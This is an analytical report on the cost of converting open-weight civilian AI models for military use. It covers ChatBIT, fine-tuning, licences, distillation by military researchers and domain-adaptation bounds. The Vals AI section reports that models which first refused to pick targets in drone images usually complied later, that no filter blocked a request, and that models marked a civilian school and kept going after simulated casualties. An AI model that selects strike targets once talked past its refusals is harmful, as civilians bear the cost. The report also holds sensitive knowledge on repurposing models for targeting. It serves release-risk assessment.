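# How cheaply civilian AI models can be repurposed for military tasks by fine-tuning

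## What converting a civilian model involves

Most AI models start out as civilian products, such as chatbots, coding assistants and programs that label photographs. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and train further. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose. Armies and arms makers can fine-tune an open-weight model as freely as a hospital can. The conversion cost is what they spend on the data, computing, skilled labour and testing needed to bring a released model to a stated standard on a military task. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs some estimate of this cost, because a model that an army could convert in a weekend poses a different problem from one that would take years.

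The best-known conversion is ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool. Reuters reported on 1 November 2024 that six Chinese researchers had built it on a language model from Meta (Pomfret and Pang 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). Two of the six worked at the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The researchers' own paper, *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues 2024), describes collecting about 100,000 dialogue records online and fine-tuning LLaMA-13B on them. LLaMA-13B is the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA model, and its licence barred military use.

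Pomfret and Pang reported that ChatBIT beat other models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model. Readers could easily mistake the 90% for ChatBIT's own score. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) ties the figure to Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that American academics and their partners had also built on LLaMA-13B. But Vicuna's developers had compared it with ChatGPT, using GPT-4 only to grade the answers. On 80 general questions unrelated to war, GPT-4 gave Vicuna 638 points and ChatGPT 693, which puts Vicuna at 92% of ChatGPT's score. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) calls the exercise "fun and non-scientific".

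Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B on military questions using BLEU and ROUGE, which count how many words and short phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. These are small leads over a model with no military fine-tuning, and an answer phrased like the reference can score well even if an analyst couldn't rely on it. Cheung relays two examples that look more favorable to ChatBIT. In one, ChatBIT described the US Army Research Laboratory fully and correctly, while Vicuna got it wrong. But the researchers picked those examples, and two answers are too few to count as a test.

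Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Pomfret and Pang that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". A spokesperson added, in a statement carried by Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, questioned what the researchers had achieved, calling 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) that go into most language models. Pineau was comparing fine-tuning data with pretraining data, and conversion can be cheap mostly because fine-tuning needs so much less.

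### Training, fine-tuning and release

A language model is essentially a very large formula whose adjustable numbers are called weights, or parameters. Pretraining sets the weights by running text through the model, comparing its prediction of each next token with the actual token, and adjusting them slightly to improve its predictions. Pretraining LLaMA-13B took about a trillion tokens and, going by LMSYS's figures, 135,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one specialised processor).

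Fine-tuning starts from a trained model's weights and continues training on far fewer examples than pretraining used. LMSYS turned LLaMA-13B into Vicuna in one day on eight GPUs, using about 70,000 conversations, for around $300. That is roughly 190 GPU-hours, about a seven-hundredth of the 135,000 used in pretraining. Anyone who starts from published weights does not have to pay for that pretraining.

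A set of 100,000 records is ordinary for fine-tuning and larger than Vicuna's, so its size doesn't indicate that ChatBIT failed. Pineau's doubt is still reasonable when applied to how much new military knowledge so few records can contain, which overlap scores can't determine. Vicuna's $300 covers only computing, and its training conversations came from a website where users had already shared them. For Alpaca, a similar chatbot from Stanford, LMSYS lists $500 for the examples and $100 for the training, so even in a small project the data cost five times as much as the computing.

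Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. A cheaper kind leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters, which are numbers attached to the existing layers that shift the model's answers in the wanted direction. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Cheung describes as crucial to Chinese work on Llama because it avoids retraining the whole model. LoRA also needs less memory, so the training can run on more modest hardware. Because the added parameters are stored in a small separate file, one base model can serve several purposes with a different file for each.

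All of this requires possession of the weights. In a closed release, the developer keeps them on its own servers and sells access, so it can watch how customers use the model, turn some away, or stop the service. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. Nobody can switch off a model whose weights others have already copied, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that developers cannot recall open-weight models. A military user does not give up much by using an open-weight model, since the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that such models lagged the leading closed ones by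 less than a year.

Converting a model means adapting it from its source domain, the data it was first trained on, to a target domain, the data of the task someone now wants it for. For ChatBIT, the source domain was general text and the target domain was Chinese dialogue about military affairs. According to Cheung, Chinese researchers complained that Llama's training data had little specifically military content and too little Chinese.

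### Why one price cannot cover military work

Some military tasks require hardly any conversion. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) found that Microsoft's Copilot assistant summarised a handbook and a mission report well without any military fine-tuning. Commercial drones are similar. Many can already navigate by themselves and follow a person or an object, as Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) note in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*. Tracking a truck to film it takes much the same skill as tracking it to aim a weapon.

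Answering questions on doctrine, roughly ChatBIT's job, is somewhat further from what a civilian model is trained to do. The model can already handle language, but the vocabulary is specialized and the model lacks many of the facts. Johansson and Riihonen describe a NATO study group that singled out accurate knowledge of military jargon as something such chatbots need.

Other tasks need much more than a language model. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state arms and aircraft maker, paired Llama 2 with a second program that learns by trial and error to choose radar-jamming strategies in simulated air combat. According to Cheung, the strategies' scores in the simulation rose by about 25 to 31%. Somebody also had to build the simulation and make its radars behave like real ones, so an estimate that counted only the cost of training Llama would miss most of the work.

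Recognising vehicles in radar images is harder still. Civilian vision models are first trained on photographs, where edges and colours help identify objects. Those cues are much less useful in a radar image, which is a map of echoes. A tank may appear in it as a cluster of bright points whose pattern changes with the viewing angle. Labels are also scarce, and few can be found online, because they must come from someone who knows which vehicle stood where when the radar passed over.

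Access to training data can matter as much as the amount a task requires. ChatBIT's developers collected theirs online. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* describes a different kind of military language model, which a Chinese state-owned defence institute applied to patent in December 2024. Its training data would include reports from human sources, intercepted signals and technical intelligence. A state with large intelligence services may already have such material in its archives, though not in a form ready for training. An armed group could not obtain it, even with money to buy it.

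The cost of conversion also depends on how accurate the model has to be. An officer who reads a summary can catch a mistake in it, so a model that is right most of the time may be good enough. There is less room for error when a model labels vehicles for a weapon, and the last few points of accuracy usually take more data than the many before them. Boulanin and colleagues observe that the computing and infrastructure needed to repurpose a model vary with its training data and with whether it generates content. The task and the required accuracy add further variation, so estimating the cost of converting a model requires specifying both.

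### The three parts of the cost

The cost of converting a civilian model for a specific military task includes teaching the model the skill, overcoming its refusals, and providing everything around the model. These parts are best estimated separately because the one that gets the most press coverage is often the smallest.

Teaching the skill means closing the gap between the domain the model was trained on and the one it will be used in. This takes examples, the computing power to train on them, and people who know how to do it. The $300 spent on training Vicuna falls under this step. Its cost can be close to zero, as with Copilot's summaries, or it can make up most of the total, as it probably would for radar images.

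Many developers train their chat models to refuse certain requests, and a military user may have to undo that training. *Beyond the Binary* reports that users can get past built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, among other methods. Some developers now claim that their safeguards are tamper-resistant, meaning that they survive further training by someone who holds the weights. If that is true, removing refusals takes more work. ChatBIT didn't need this step because LLaMA-13B came straight from pretraining, with no refusal training to undo. Many other military uses won't need it either. A chat model has little reason to refuse an encyclopaedic question about an American army laboratory, and a program that sorts radar images into vehicle types cannot refuse at all.

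The third part is the largest and least visible. It includes obtaining the data and clearing it for use, testing the result, fitting the model into the systems soldiers already have, and updating it as equipment and opponents change. (The labour and permissions needed to obtain examples fall under this part, although the number of examples the model needs falls under skill.) Johansson and Riihonen asked Copilot the same question on different days and got different suggestions for no apparent reason, and they conclude that any military application would need very heavy testing. They also found that a language model used for logistics would have to work with other tools, which somebody must connect to it.

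A recent American case gives some idea of how long this takes. On 16 June 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chatbot would soon join the Pentagon's in-house AI platform. It arrived on 31 August, for unclassified work only, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes as months of security testing. OpenAI was a willing supplier and the product could already write and summarise, so almost all of the delay must have come from the third part.

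A large bureaucracy tests more than a militia would, so not everyone would need those months. The parts also affect one another, because a stricter test means trainers must collect more examples, which raises the cost of teaching the model the skill. The third part is unknown for ChatBIT. Zhang and colleagues collected data and ran a benchmark, but Pomfret and Pang could not establish whether the model ever went into service.

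### Why a licence adds legal risk but no technical cost

The licence is separate from these three parts. Zhang and colleagues name the first LLaMA as ChatBIT's base model. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2, but the February 2023 date in their story fits the first LLaMA, and Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) gives Llama 2's release date as 18 July 2023. The earlier, stricter terms therefore applied. Meta offered the first LLaMA for non-commercial research and, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) recorded, decided on access case by case. Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* forbids use for "military purposes" and for surveillance, ends automatically on any breach, and places disputes under the courts of San Mateo County, California.

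The licence terms have no effect on the model file. The weights contain no check on who is running them or why, and they can be fine-tuned on military records just as they can on recipes. A user who ignores the licence needs no extra data, computing or skill, but does run the risk that Meta will find out, sue, win and collect damages. That risk is real for a Californian defence contractor, whose lawyers will probably steer it to another model, but close to zero for the Academy of Military Science. Cheung calls such terms "paper tigers". The drone maker DJI has had the same experience with hardware. Boulanin and colleagues recount that DJI has publicly and unequivocally opposed the weaponisation of its products, yet both states and armed groups have flown them in war on a massive scale.

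Chinese developers have written similar clauses. DeepSeek (2023) barred its models from "military use in any way", under a licence governed by Chinese law, with disputes heard in the courts of Hangzhou. DeepSeek also reserved the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", though it is hard to see how it could do this to a model running on someone else's disconnected machine. It later released a version of its V3 model under the MIT licence, as a participant in the Open Source Initiative's forum thread *DeepSeek-R1* noted at the time. The MIT licence is short and permissive, and does not mention military use.

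That change matters even for users who obey the law. A contractor worried about one model's terms can switch to a model of similar quality without them, so a licence adds at most the price of switching to the conversion cost. International rules do not compensate for this. A 2025 commentary on ChatBIT from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, found that global forums on AI had paid little attention to regulating military use of open-source models.

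## Choosing the task, the user and the point of comparison

Before calling a conversion cheap, an assessor has to specify the task, the standard of success, the user and what that user would do otherwise. Fifty thousand dollars is a trivial sum for a defence ministry but perhaps a year's budget for a militia, and either would be overpaying if a model already on the internet could do the same job without fine-tuning.

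The task has to be narrow. Wood, Robbins and colleagues, in *Stop Saying "AI"*, use military examples to argue that "AI" lumps together many kinds of system, each with its own uses and limits. "Targeting" is nearly as vague. It can mean identifying an officer's online accounts, finding where someone took a photograph, or steering a drone towards a vehicle. A model that is good at one of these tasks may be hopeless at another.

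A usable standard states how accurate the model must be, how often, and on what material. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested how well several models, with no further training, could work out where social media photographs were taken. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and Anthropic's own Sonnet 5 had nearly the same median error (385 km and 384 km), but Kimi K3 placed 16.7% of the photographs within 1 km of the right spot and Sonnet 5 only 9.9%. Kimi K3 might be adequate without fine-tuning for someone who has hundreds of photographs and needs to locate only a few of them accurately, but someone who has to locate one particular photograph couldn't rely on either model.

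### Three kinds of user

A state military with legal access to the best models usually has archives, trained staff and willing suppliers. The US military has used machine vision in targeting since 2021, according to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026). In the 2026 war with Iran, it used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's Maven system, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). Licences have also loosened for such users. Meta's terms for Llama had prohibited military uses, but The Intercept (2024) reported that the company relaxed them on 4 November 2024. Because the US military already has these options, a new open-weight model probably saves it little on tasks that its existing systems cover. A state military should in principle tolerate little error and spend heavily on testing. However, Kane and Chaudhry question whether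 the Pentagon can evaluate systems before deploying them, so an assessor shouldn't assume strict testing just because the user is a state.

A state barred from some models by licence or export rules may have as many engineers as one that isn't, but it has a different set of models to choose from. Recorded Future judged that China's military and defence industry had very likely built intelligence tools on models from Meta and OpenAI, and on domestic models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and others. If one American developer withholds its weights, these users can switch to another model. Data can limit them more than access to models does. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science complained that they had too little text for training models on defence technology, and that state secrets were difficult to use for training.

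A small armed group has little data, few specialists and nowhere to run proper tests. Anthropic expects AI to help low-resource groups mainly by giving them expertise they never had, though materials will remain a bottleneck in many cases. Such a group may accept a much higher error rate than an army would, which lets it spend less on data and testing. But a group with ten drones can't waste many of them on false alarms, so its tolerance for errors also depends on the task. A group that can afford to convert a model may still be unable to do it if no member knows how. The assessor therefore has to assume a level of skill as well as a budget for each user, as OpenAI did when it imagined a well-resourced attacker for its own open-weight release.

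### Marginal cost against four alternatives

The marginal cost of a conversion is what a user spends to reach the standard by converting the new model, minus what the same user would spend to reach it another way:

marginal cost = cost with the new model − cost with the alternative

A negative result means the release saves the user money. If the alternative can't reach the standard at any price the user could pay, there is no cost to subtract, and the assessor should record that the release makes the task possible. The marginal risk, meaning how much harm follows from that, is a separate judgement.

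Four alternatives are worth pricing. Suppose a user wants to sort messages by topic with 95% accuracy, and adapting a newly released model to do this would cost $50,000 (both figures are invented).

| Alternative | Cost of the alternative | Marginal cost of converting the new model |
|---|---|---|
| The new model used as it is | $5,000, but only 80% accuracy | $45,000 for 15 more points |
| The best open model already available, converted | $60,000 | −$10,000 |
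| A model trained from scratch | $5 million | −$4.95 million |
| Analysts working without AI | $400,000 | −$350,000 |

The same release saves this user nearly $5 million or $10,000, depending on which row is used as the point of comparison. The unmodified new model can't be compared on price alone, because it doesn't meet the accuracy standard. In that comparison, the marginal cost is the price of the extra accuracy from fine-tuning, and it would be zero if the unmodified model were already good enough.

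### The model as released: the Vals AI study

Vals AI, an independent evaluator, tested models without fine-tuning in *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026). It gave them aerial images and asked them to find people and targets. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that the test covered 14 models from eight developers, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and two Chinese models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

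Most of the drone images were synthetic. The researchers built a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, armoured vehicles, civilians, journalists and medics, and saved frames from almost 200 camera positions. In a longer exercise, models surveyed a battlefield and reported whether people were visible. When a model reported people, a simulated strike followed, and most models continued the task after seeing the casualties. The researchers also used real satellite images of Minab, Iran, from 2024 and 2025. An American strike there in February 2026 hit a school beside a military complex.

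*AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half of the models identified military targets when first asked. The rates behind that summary vary widely. For the drone images, *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 selected at least one target 71% of the time, Sonnet 5.5 36% and GPT-6 Astra 6%. Models that refused at first usually complied later, and no developer's filter blocked any request. For this task, then, overcoming refusals adds almost nothing to the cost, whether the weights are open or closed.

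Vals AI did not measure targeting accuracy, and some of the results suggest that a careful military would reject the models. Opus 5.5 marked the Minab school as a target in 69% of 32 trials. Three OpenAI models never marked it when first asked, but GPT-6 Astra selected so few targets in the drone images that it may have left the school unmarked more because it was refusing the task than because it recognised a school. The models also did not have to decide whether to strike, which they typically refuse to do.

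According to EconoTimes, Vals AI considered general-purpose models impractical for live targeting because they respond too slowly and drones carry too little computing power. A drone that recognises targets in flight therefore still needs a smaller model, which someone has to train.

### Other models, and people

The best open model already available is often the most informative comparison, and Anthropic's tests give a rough idea of how the results of that comparison vary by task. When models estimated where Twitter users lived from a week of their posts, the best Claude model had a median error of 20.1 km and Kimi K3, an open model, had one of 26.4 km. When they wrote guidance software for a simulated attack drone, Opus 5's code hit the target vehicle on 20% of launches and Kimi K3's on 1.6%. If a developer published the weights of a model as strong as Opus 5, people trying to locate Twitter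 users would gain little over Kimi K3, but people writing drone software would gain a lot.

These scores were measured before any fine-tuning, so the difference in conversion costs could be larger or smaller. The drone flights took place only in simulation. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which gives it a commercial interest in how people see open ones. Estimates of this kind also need a date, because the baseline changes as new models are released. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and an assessor working a month earlier would have had to use an older model as the baseline, which might have made the model being assessed look like a bigger advance.

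Converting a language model almost always looks cheap compared with training one from scratch, as it did for Vicuna. But hardly any armed group, and few armies, would have pretrained a large language model if they couldn't download one, so most of that saving is hypothetical. The comparison is more useful for small vision models. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes drones of the kind used in Ukraine that recognise targets with a model running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card. A model that small needs relatively little computing to train, even from scratch. The labelled images probably cost more than the computing whether the model is fine-tuned or trained from scratch, so downloading a large civilian model would save money mainly if it reduced the number of labels needed.

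The non-AI alternative is usually to have people do the work. In another of Anthropic's tests, models read simulated social media posts, linked accounts that belonged to the same person and sorted people into categories of interest. Anthropic estimates that an analyst would need about 2.5 hours just to read a typical sample of about 37,000 words, whereas its Mythos Preview model finished the whole assessment in about 11 minutes. The researchers had no human scores to compare on accuracy, so the test shows only a saving in time. For an intelligence agency, that saving mostly means lower wage costs or a chance to read material that now goes unread. A group with no analysts might not attempt the task without the model.

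Some users need neither analysts nor a converted model, because they can use intelligence that someone else has already produced. *When Commercial Satellites Become Wartime Intelligence* (Villanueva, 2026) cites reports that MizarVision, a Chinese company, published AI-enhanced images of American military assets in the Middle East, which people can read without using AI themselves. Such sources may not last through a war, however, since satellite firms such as Planet Labs have reportedly restricted access to some conflict imagery.

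### Why closed release is not a zero-risk baseline

Customers of a closed model can use it directly, as Vals AI did, or train their own model on its answers. The second practice, called distillation, is common and mostly uncontroversial in the industry. A user gives a strong "teacher" model a collection of texts or images, stores its answer to each, and trains a smaller "student" model to give the same answers. The student picks up some of the teacher's skill at that task, though the user has never had access to the teacher's weights.

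This can make a conversion much cheaper, because the teacher does work that people would otherwise do by hand. According to EconoTimes, Vals AI raised the possibility that users could have general-purpose models label large amounts of battlefield footage and then train autonomous targeting systems on it. The student would also copy the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher mislabels schools as military buildings, the student will learn to do the same unless someone pays to have the labels checked.

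Chinese military researchers have already trained models on the answers of American ones. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reports on a Reuters review that drew on Jamestown Foundation research and covered more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. The review found that researchers linked to the Chinese army widely use distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, and that some used OpenAI or Anthropic models as the source. Researchers in one army unit, Unit 96941, wanted a tool to summarise sensitive military source code, but considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then used these to train a domestic model that could run entirely inside military networks. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, adds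 that the researchers found no significant difference between the domestic model's summaries and GPT-3.5's in accuracy, completeness or concision. The model's developers made this comparison themselves, and it covers only one narrow task.

Aaj TV's *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, gives a second case. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a program that classifies social media posts. Like the tool in the first case, this program is not a weapon. The story also covers an image-processing model for drones and a target-recognition model for simulated naval operations. Researchers used distillation in both to fit a model onto small hardware, but the story names no American teacher model for either. The figure of 80 documents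 is therefore weak evidence of how often American models served as teachers. It may still understate the practice because, as Cheung points out, Chinese military papers appear one to two years after the work they describe, and institutions have good reason not to publish their most sensitive work.

Anthropic told Reuters that it does not offer Claude commercially in China and monitors for violations of its policies. Such measures can make collecting a model's answers slower and more expensive. They can't take back answers that someone has already collected, and Anthropic warned that distilled models may lose the original's safeguards. Distilled models remain weaker overall than the originals, according to Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the data company Sapien, but a user with one narrow task may not need the original's other abilities.

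To estimate what publishing a model's weights would add, an assessor should subtract what the user could already get by paying for access. For labelling ordinary photographs, open weights might spare the user only the fees and the risk that the developer closes the account. They would help a user with secret data more. Unit 96941, for example, could have run GPT-3.5 inside its own network from the start if OpenAI had published the weights.

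## What domain adaptation theory can and cannot say about the cost

Labelled examples are often the most expensive part of teaching a model a new skill, so an assessor would like to know how many a conversion needs before anybody has collected them. Domain adaptation theory is the branch of statistical learning theory that deals with using a model on data unlike its training data. Its theorems relate a model's error in the target domain to its error in the source domain and to the distance between the two domains. They can sometimes show that a conversion will be cheap, but they can't show that one will be expensive, even though people often read them that way.

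### The bound and its proof

The best-known result is the one that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved for classifiers that answer yes or no. Suppose someone trains a classifier on the source domain only and then uses it, unchanged, in the target domain. Then

target error ≤ source error + ½ × domain divergence + λ

The source error is how often the classifier is wrong on the kind of data it learned from. Domain divergence, which runs from 0 to 2, measures how much the two sets of inputs differ for a given class of classifiers, such as all linear classifiers or all possible weight settings of one network. λ (lambda) is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the class can reach. With a source error of 3%, a divergence of 0.1 and a λ of 2%, the target error can be at most 3 + 5 + 2 = 10%, because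 the bound counts half the divergence.

The exact definition of divergence uses pairs of classifiers from the class. Each pair has a rate of disagreement on source inputs and a rate of disagreement on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two rates for any pair. The proof follows from this definition in three steps, where h is the trained classifier and h* is the classifier that achieves λ.

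1. In the target domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on target inputs.
2. By the definition of divergence, their disagreement on target inputs is at most their disagreement on source inputs plus half the divergence.
3. In the source domain, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. So their disagreement there is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

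Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of h* sum to λ.

λ is the least intuitive part. Imagine a civilian classifier that marks trucks in drone footage, and a military user who wants to mark only military trucks in the same footage. The images are identical, so the divergence is zero. But if 30% of the images show a civilian truck, the right answer for those images is "yes" in one domain and "no" in the other, and any single classifier must get each of them wrong once. λ is therefore at least 0.30. This needn't worry the military user, who has no use for a model that is good at both jobs and can fine-tune it until it forgets the civilian one.

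Nobody can measure λ without labelled target data, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that with enough of it there would be no need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments they assumed that λ was negligible. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows that λ appears only because the proof uses h*. A proof that uses the true labels instead replaces λ with the error from applying one domain's correct labelling to the other. In the truck example that error is again 30%, and an assessor still needs target labels to know it.

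### Estimating divergence by telling the domains apart

Divergence is easier to estimate, since it requires only unlabelled inputs. An assessor collects equal numbers from the two domains, marks each with the domain it came from, and trains a classifier to guess which is which. If this domain classifier has error rate e, the estimate is

divergence = 2(1 − 2e)

The divergence is 0 when a domain classifier does no better than chance (e = 0.5) and 2 when it makes no errors (e = 0).

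The test tends to underestimate the divergence between domains. Training finds a good domain classifier but not necessarily the best one, and the bound uses a version of divergence, based on disagreements between pairs of classifiers, that is at least as large as the version the test measures. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that a valid bound needs an overestimate, which nobody can compute efficiently even for linear classifiers. A small estimate therefore suggests that the domains are similar but doesn't prove it.

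The measured divergence between two domains also depends on the class of classifiers used to measure it. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with source and target points mixed together on a plane. The divergence was low for linear classifiers, which could not separate the points, and much higher for nonlinear ones, which separated them fairly well. Large neural networks are among the most flexible classifiers. They can tell two domains apart by sensor noise or compression artefacts that have no bearing on the task, and the measured divergence is then high.

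The full theorem has a further term that corrects for the limited number of unlabelled inputs. This correction grows with the VC dimension of the class, a measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Ben-David and colleagues used Amazon product reviews, represented by counts of 1,600 words and word pairs. Linear classifiers on such data have a VC dimension of 1,601. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews per domain, about what they had, the correction is nearly 10, even though an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the correction to 0.1 would take roughly 100 million reviews from each domain.

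They left out the correction, and the rest of the bound was still useful for comparing source domains. They trained classifiers to tell positive reviews from negative ones, using reviews of books, DVDs, electronics or kitchenware as the source domain and clothing as the target. Source domains with a larger estimated divergence from clothing also gave higher error on it. For books and DVDs the distance alone was well above ½, so the bound couldn't usefully predict the error rate, but it ranked the source domains correctly. An assessor could use the same test to guess which of several released models is the best starting point, provided that λ is small for all of them.

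### Why the bound can show that conversion is easy but never that it is hard

Suppose someone wants to use a classifier trained on photographs to classify radar images. If the source error is 3% and λ is 2%, both invented and generous figures, the bound depends only on how well a domain classifier can tell photographs from radar images.

| Error of the domain classifier | Divergence | Bound on target error |
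|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5% |
| 47.5% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 40% | 0.40 | 25% |
| 25% | 1.00 | 55% |
| 1% | 1.96 | 103% |

Telling a photograph from a radar image is easy, so a domain classifier could realistically have an error rate of 1%. The divergence is then 2(1 − 2 × 0.01) = 1.96 out of a possible 2. Half of that, 0.98, goes into the bound, and the other terms raise the total to 103%. No classifier can have an error above 100%, so this bound is uninformative. For the bound to fall to 10%, the domain classifier would have to be wrong 47.5% of the time, meaning the two kinds of image were almost indistinguishable.

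Yet engineers have successfully fine-tuned networks pretrained on photographs to recognise vehicles in radar images. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers a classifier that has seen no target labels, and fine-tuning supplies them. Even for a classifier that hasn't been fine-tuned, an upper limit of 103% on the error rules nothing out, since an error rate can't exceed 100%.

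The misreading is common enough to appear in teaching material. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) says the bound means that the larger the divergence and the joint error, the less a source classifier will generalise. Larger values certainly weaken the guarantee. The actual error may also rise, as it did with the Amazon reviews, but that finding is specific to those data and doesn't follow from the inequality.

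*On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) gives a simple example in which a divergence measure overstates the error that can remain after training on source data. The source data are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 2, the target data are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the classifier has to learn a cut-off whose true value is ½. A classifier that puts the cut-off at 1 misjudges half of the target numbers but only a quarter of the source numbers. The difference of ¼ is the divergence on a measure closely related to Ben-David's, and it suggests that an error of 25% might remain however much source data the learner has. But half of the source numbers lie between 0 and 1 and are exactly as informative as target numbers, so about two source examples are as useful as one target example.

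In another of their examples, the inputs lie on two spheres of different sizes with the same centre, and the task classifier is a flat cut through that centre. Distance from the centre separates the two domains perfectly, yet a cut learned on one sphere is also correct on the other. Photographs and radar images surely don't match that neatly, but a domain classifier's success can't show how well they match, because it would succeed either way.

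An assessor can still use the bound as a screening test. For example, an army might want to use civilian drone software that follows and films a truck to follow the same trucks with the same camera. A domain classifier, trained to tell civilian footage from military footage, will do little better than chance, and the labels agree, so the theory supports estimating the cost of teaching the skill as near zero. If the classifier can tell the two apart, the assessor should record the cost as "unknown" rather than "expensive", because "expensive" would make the release look safer than anyone has shown it to be.

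### Bounds that someone has computed for neural networks

A test like this is worth running only if the bound is informative in at least some realistic cases, which is doubtful for neural networks. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, surveyed 25 published bounds for learners without target labels. None of the original papers had computed its whole bound, and 22 of the bounds contained a term like λ that cannot be estimated from the available data. The Ben-David bound is also poorly suited to this purpose because its divergence is practical to compute only for restricted classes of classifier, and because it depends on the VC dimension, which for a neural network grows with the number of weights multiplied by the number of layers and reaches many millions for even a modest network.

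Breitholtz and Johansson then calculated four of the more promising bounds on two tasks they had designed to be favourable. In the first, networks classified handwritten digits as low or high. Both the source and target domains contained plain digits and digits blended into photographic backgrounds, but in different proportions. In the second, networks identified chest X-rays with no finding. The images came from two hospital collections, and a fifth of the target collection went into the source data. Each kind of target image therefore also occurred in the source domain, though it could be up to about 11 times rarer there.

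All four bounds were above 1 on both tasks, which makes them useless. Much of the looseness came from the terms that account for limited training data, and the distance between the domains often made those terms larger. A bound above 1 is therefore not good evidence that two domains are far apart.

The researchers did make some of the bounds informative. The bounds they used grow with the distance a network's weights move during training, which is large if the weights start from random values. They first trained the network briefly on part of the source data and counted only the movement after that, which brought some bounds below 1. The tightest bound that didn't need target labels gives more weight to source examples of kinds that are more common in the target domain.

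Reweighting requires overlap, meaning that every input that can occur in the target domain can also occur in the source domain. It cannot help with radar images if the source data contain only photographs. Breitholtz and Johansson note that even a standard benchmark pair, photographed house numbers and handwritten digits, clearly violates this condition. They also assumed that the weights were known exactly, which is unrealistic for images. So the best available guarantees for neural networks cover a change like using the same camera in a different region, but not a change of sensor.

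The theory fits language models even less well. *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* (Acuna, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) extends the Ben-David bound to a wider family of divergences and notes that similar bounds hold for more than two classes. Such a bound could in principle cover a model that sorts messages by topic, but a model like ChatBIT, which writes its answers, has no single error rate to bound.

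### What changes when there are target labels

All of this concerns models that learn nothing from labelled target data. Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, call the basic bound loose because it includes no strategy for adapting. Redko and colleagues list seven papers on the hardness of domain adaptation, and the five that prove some form of adaptation impossible all assume that the learner has no target labels. These proofs therefore don't cover fine-tuning on labelled examples.

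Ben-David and colleagues also have a theorem for a learner with labels from both domains. The learner gives weight α to its error on target examples and 1 − α to its error on source examples, and picks the classifier with the lowest weighted error. Leaving out constants and logarithms,

target error ≤ best achievable target error + 2B√(α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β)) + 2(1 − α)A

Here β is the share of the labelled examples that come from the target domain. A accounts for the error from relying on the wrong domain and equals half the divergence plus λ. B accounts for the error from having too few examples and is roughly √(V/m), where V is the VC dimension and m is the number of labelled examples. If α is 1, the term with A disappears, so the distance between the domains no longer affects the bound.

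Under the formula, it is best to drop the source examples, however many there are, once there are more than V/A² target examples. Ben-David and colleagues chose values of 1,601 for V and 0.715 for A to resemble the Amazon reviews, which puts this threshold at about 3,130 labelled target reviews. The threshold is lower for more distant domains. In the radar example, A is 0.98 + 0.02 = 1.00, so the threshold would be about 1,600 with the same V.

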